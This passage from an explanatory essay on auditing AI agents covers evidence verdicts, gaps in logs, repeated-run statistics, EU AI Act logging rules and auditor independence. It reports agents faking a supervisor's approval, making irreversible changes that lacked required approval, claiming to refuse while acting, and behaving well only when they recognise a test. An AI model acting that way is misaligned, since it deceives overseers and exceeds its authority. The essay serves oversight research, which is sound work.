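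The store's statement specifies none of these. A better version would be that before the agent issued any refund above 100 in March, a supervisor had approved a refund of that amount for that order. The auditor could check this against the payment company's list of refunds and the approvals system's log, neither of which the agent writes.

The auditor can then reach one of three verdicts. The claim is *contradicted* if the records show that at least one covered action broke the policy. It is *supported* if the records show that they include every covered action and that each one complied. In all other cases it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

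If the approvals log is complete, runs B and C both contradict the store's claim, because each paid out 140 without Lee's approval. The raised limit in run B would need a separate claim. An auditor with only the store's database would have to answer "undecidable" for all three runs, including the honest one.

The third verdict comes from *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which applies it to single actions. The paper points out that one missing field can make a rule uncheckable, however many events the log holds. It lists five things an auditor has to establish, and a record can fail on any one of them.

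| What the auditor has to establish | A record that isn't enough |
|---|---|
| What happened | A log of a database call without the query or the data returned |
| In what context | A log of a sent email that omits an earlier, blocked attempt to send a different one |
| Whether the action followed the policy | A log with no field for approvals |
| Who was responsible | A log of one agent's call that omits the agent that delegated the task |
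| Whether the evidence is trustworthy | A table that anyone with access can edit |

### One claim about a month of emails

Zhao's main example, invented for teaching, is a firm whose agent summarizes documents and emails them. The firm's policy is that a person must approve each external email with an attachment before the agent sends it, and the approval must name the recipient and the file. The claim is that every such email in March complied.

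Three records are relevant: one written by the agent, one by a server that issues permissions, and one by the mail gateway that every external email must pass through.

| Evidence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | Claim undecidable | A configuration doesn't record what the agent sent |
| Email 19: all three records agree, and the approval came four seconds before delivery | This email complied | Three separate writers recorded the same recipient and file |
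| Email 23: a user confirmed it in the agent's chat window, but the server's complete log holds no approval | Claim contradicted | The policy requires an approval from the server |
| Email 31: the agent's log names no approval, and the server's log for that hour is lost | This email undecidable | An approval may have existed |
| The gateway shows four emails, and the agent's signed log shows three | Fourth email undecidable | A person may have sent it from the same account |

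Email 23 resembles run C, in which the agent typed "Lee" into the approval field. In both cases, the only record of an approval is one that the agent or its software wrote. Under a draft internet standard that Zhao cites, confirmations in an agent's own interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The user may well have wanted to send the email, which is compatible with the verdict.

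The claim is about every email, so email 23 alone disproves it, even though two other emails remain undecidable. Emails that fit the claim, such as email 19, could prove it only if every email were accounted for.

Let $A$ be the set of actions the claim covers and $L$ the set the auditor can see. Passing checks establish that every action in $L$ complied. The claim follows only if nothing is missing:

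$$A \subseteq L.$$

If the agent could have sent an unapproved email without changing anything the auditor reads, the records for March are consistent with the claim being either true or false. As with the earlier pairs of identical runs, no method can tell the two cases apart, so a careful auditor can't answer "supported".

Zhao's proofs assume that the audited party may leave actions out of its records but never invents any. This assumption is strong, since Dai and colleagues easily made a harness write false entries. The assumption also matters for email 23. The agent's account is shared, so the gateway's log alone doesn't show who sent the email, and the auditor has to rely on the agent's own entry to identify the sender. An operator has little reason to invent a violation, but a faulty harness could record a false one by accident.

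### Signatures and missing entries

Vendors often offer signed logs as audit trails. Nian and colleagues rank a log's protection in four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. A signature can't reveal that the software failed to write an entry, a weakness that Dai and colleagues also found in hash chains. In the email example, the agent's signed log lists three emails, and the signature would still be valid if the agent had sent a fourth without logging it.

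Financial auditors have long tested for missing entries by starting from an outside source, such as a bank's confirmation, and looking for the matching entry in the company's books. They also work from the books to the outside source to find entries for things that never happened. For the store, this means matching every payment on the payment company's list to an entry in the agent's log, and then every refund in the log to a payment. The external ledger that Dai and colleagues built serves the same purpose for a coding agent.

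Some designs make gaps easier to notice. In *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed architecture for recording what agents do, software outside the agent numbers every event on each monitored channel, so an omitted entry leaves a gap in the sequence. An event on an unmonitored channel leaves no gap. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt for it. The receipts are hard to forge, but when the agent's owner asks a log for all of them, the owner can't tell whether the log's operator has left some out. The owner can reduce this risk by downloading the whole log or having services send their receipts to several independent logs.

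A genuine record can also cover less than it seems to. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a company that took digital fingerprints of the content at 3,413 public addresses. It excluded 82 of them because its software may have read only part of the content. In 74 of these cases, the software had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most it could read. A signature on one of those 74 fingerprints would be valid but would cover only the first eight megabytes of the content.

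Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend that every important record show whether the reading finished, which population it came from, and what it excluded and why. Step checks could carry the same information. A report that "all 400 checks passed" is much more useful if it also lists the tables the checks read and any queries that timed out.

### The same task, many times

An ADARE script performs the same actions every time, so a second run mostly confirms the first. But an agent may act differently from the same starting state, so a single run that passes every check may be luck.

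Khurdi used AgentRelBench to measure how much luck is involved. Nine models attempted 20 tasks in customer-service and IT-support software, for a total of 2,128 runs, with between 8 and 32 attempts at each task in the main tests. Every run began with a fresh copy of the database and ended with a complete state diff. A run counted as damaging if the agent made an irreversible change outside its task. A wrong change within the task counted as a failure but not as damage.

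In one task, the agent is asked to reopen an incident and advance a change request. The change request needs approval from a review board, and none is on record, so the agent should reopen the incident but refuse to advance the change request. An operator could reset the change request afterward, but Khurdi still counts advancing it as irreversible because a reset doesn't supply the approval the agent skipped.

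If an agent causes damage with probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent, the probability that $n$ runs are all clean is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 32 runs, or about 16%, so a single run has about an 84% chance of showing no damage. The chance of seeing no damage is $0.84^{17} \approx 5.2\%$ in 17 runs and $0.84^{18} \approx 4.3\%$ in 18, so an auditor would need 18 runs to bring that chance below 5%. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for each model.

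| Model | Damaging runs | Chance that one run is clean | Runs needed to bring the chance of seeing no damage below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12 of 16 | 25% | 3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12 of 32 | 63% | 7 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 4 of 16 | 75% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 of 32 | 84% | 18 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 of 32 | 88% | 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 16 | 94% | 47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1 of 16 | 94% | 47 |

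These numbers are rough because five damaging runs in 32 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 5.3% to 32.8%. An auditor would need 56 runs at the lowest rate and 8 at the highest.

No model caused damage on every run of any task. To test this, Khurdi held out three models until the method was fixed. These models produced 42 damaging runs across five model-task pairs, and each pair also had clean runs. On average, a single run of one of these pairs would have looked clean 57.5% of the time, compared with 80% across 13 pairs for the models used in development. Khurdi had planned to rely on the held-out figure only if it covered at least eight pairs, so it only weakly supports the development figure.

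Both figures probably understate the problem. The calculation included only pairs that the researcher saw cause damage at least once. A pair with a 2% damage rate has an 85% chance of causing no damage in eight runs, and so of being left out.

The finding that no task fails every time is less certain, because the tasks were written to cause damage on only some runs and the sample has only five damaging pairs. Even if 45% of damaging pairs failed every time, a sample of five would include none of them about one time in twenty. A single run would be enough to find such a pair.

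More capable models caused damage on fewer of the 20 tasks. The smallest model did so on 7, and the four most capable did so on one each. Models have improved since Claude Opus 4.6, and if damage becomes rarer, an auditor will need more runs to find it.

### What better checks add to each run

Repetition helps only if the check can recognize damage when it occurs. Let $d$ be the share of damaging runs that a check catches. The probability that $n$ runs all pass is then

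$$(1-pd)^n.$$

Khurdi's results show how much $d$ can vary. The three held-out models made 80 attempts at the review-board task, including the 20 damaging runs mentioned earlier. The benchmark's own checks passed 18 of those 20. If the three models are treated as one agent, a complete state diff would flag 25% of runs, and an auditor would need 11 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. The benchmark's checks flagged damage in only 2.5% of runs, so an auditor relying on them would need 119 runs.

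Relying on the agent's messages could have been even worse. Llama 3.3 70B said it was refusing the change in 12 of its 16 runs, and it made the change in all 12. Anyone judging from the transcript would probably have recorded 12 safe refusals. This behavior seems specific to that model family, because GPT-OSS did it in none of its 12 damaging runs and DeepSeek in one of its four. Khurdi had hoped to present it as a general finding but dropped the idea when the held-out models didn't show it.

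A complete final diff was enough for this experiment. Step checks raise $d$ for changes that the final state no longer shows, such as the temporary change to the limit in run B. They don't change $p$, so an agent that misbehaves in 16% of runs still has an 84% chance of behaving well in the one run that the auditor examines. Examining more runs doesn't help if $d$ is zero, as it is in run C for an auditor who sees only the store's database.

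Repeated runs matter when the auditor is predicting what an agent will do. The claim about March's refunds is about the past, so the auditor can settle it by checking every refund that month, without estimating any rate. Khurdi similarly argues for checking every live run just before the agent commits a change, because testing beforehand can't certify that an agent is safe. An auditor can still use earlier tests to reject an agent that causes damage in three runs out of four.

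### Ruling out rare faults

To claim that an agent breaks a rule in fewer than 1% of runs, an auditor needs 299 clean runs, according to Kaur (2026) in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. An agent that broke the rule in 1% of runs would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. For a rate of 0.1%, the auditor needs about 2,995 clean runs. The number of clean runs needed is $n \approx 3/p$, where $p$ is the rate.

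Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in either 1% or 0.5% of trials. After 520 clean trials, the odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of about 14. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same 520 clean trials multiply the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence.

An auditor can learn more from harder tests than from extra runs. If a test makes an unsafe agent fail 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, a single pass cuts the odds that the agent is unsafe by a factor of nine. For the refund agent, the auditor could set up tasks in which Lee doesn't answer, since that is when the agent has the most reason to fill in the name anyway. The results would show how the agent behaves under that pressure, not how often it fails in ordinary work.

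All of these calculations assume independent trials, and it isn't always clear what counts as one. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reran coding agents' solutions under tighter restrictions, and every solution that had passed before still passed. For the solutions that the restrictions could have affected, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is about 5% if each solution counts as an independent trial, but 11% if each of the 25 tasks counts as only one trial. Similarly, 18 clean runs of one refund task are little evidence about a different task.

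If a model can recognize tests, its test results may not be independent at all. A thousand clean runs may all reflect a single policy of behaving well whenever the model classifies a situation as a test. Kaur treats this as a limit on how much information any number of tests can provide.

Published results often don't allow these calculations. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a rate reported as 0% without the number of trials may not even mean zero failures, because a small rate can round down to zero.

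### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require logs from agents that are "high-risk" systems, which the law defines by their use or by the product they are part of. An agent that screens job applicants would usually qualify, but the store's refund agent probably wouldn't.

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, such a system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and monitoring its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces from a distance. Those logs must include the times of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

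*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that Annex I covers. A system already in use before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterward. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

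Article 12 leaves most of an auditor's questions open:

- **Contents.** Outside biometric identification, it doesn't say which fields a log needs. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that the article asks for "traceability" without defining it.
- **Writers.** It doesn't require anyone other than the system's own software to write the log.
- **Integrity.** Ghanem and Al-Bander note that it requires automatic logs but not tamper-evident ones.
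- **Completeness.** It doesn't require a comparison with an outside record.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more optimistic about regulation in general. It describes regulators and standards bodies as converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. Of these properties, only automatic recording is explicit in Article 12.

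A log of the time and amount of every refund might therefore meet the recording duty and still not show whether Lee had approved any of them. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) makes the same point about Article 14, which requires effective human oversight. A system can keep the logs that Article 12 requires without showing that anyone was able to oversee it.

Regulators can request the logs, but *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* notes that a provider has to hand over only those under its control. If an agent uses several companies' tools, much of its history may be in those companies' logs instead.

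Standards may fill some of these gaps. A European standard on logging was open for public comment until August 2026, and the Commission is due to issue guidelines on applying Article 12 and the related requirements. Voluntary guidance is already more specific. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a requirement from the security organization OWASP that logs of critical actions include the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the outcome. An auditor could look up Lee's approval in such a log, although the name recorded there could still be false.

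### How independent is the audit?

Even with good records, the result depends on who does the checking. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every audit include three grades from 0 to 3, one each for the auditor, the auditor's software and the evidence.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's software shares with the agent | Who could falsify the evidence undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
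| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model, tools and hosting | The agent |
| 1 | Another team in the same organization | Tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different version of the model | The operator or the provider |
| 2 | An outside firm that the organization pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, but only before it commits the record |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, with a right of access | No AI components | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware |

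The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because someone who wants an undeserved pass needs to exploit only one weak point. A regulator's own auditor would get grade 0 if the audit used the agent's model to read the agent's account of itself.

The middle column matters because similar models tend to miss the same things. If $n$ reviewers' errors have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, they are worth only

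$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent reviewers. With a correlation of 0.5, this never exceeds two, however many reviewers take part. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that amounted to about two independent votes.

They also estimate what a typical internal audit would achieve, using the example of a company whose audit team reviews the provider's logs with a second agent built on the same model family. They assume that the second agent would catch about 10% of the faults the first one missed and that the team would report 60% of those. Under these assumptions, the team would report 5.9% of the missed faults that leave a trace in the logs and none of those that require tamper-evident records to detect. The 5.9% rests on assumed values, not measurements, and ranges from 2% to 16% under other plausible assumptions.

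The overall grade leaves out differences that affect how many faults an audit catches. In the same model, audits with an overall grade of 1 catch from 0 to 52% of the type of fault they handle worst. An internal team with separate software and strong evidence, graded 1, 3 and 3, does better than an outside firm graded 2 on all three. Readers should therefore look at all three grades, as Ghanem and Al-Bander advise.

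Step checks written as ordinary code do well in the middle column because they contain no model that could share the agent's blind spots. They can still contain their author's mistakes, for instance if the same developer misread the refund policy when writing both the checks and the agent's instructions. They are also less independent if they read the data through the same connector as the agent.

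The grades don't measure how much of the system the auditor can see, so an audit that scored 3 on everything could still miss run C.
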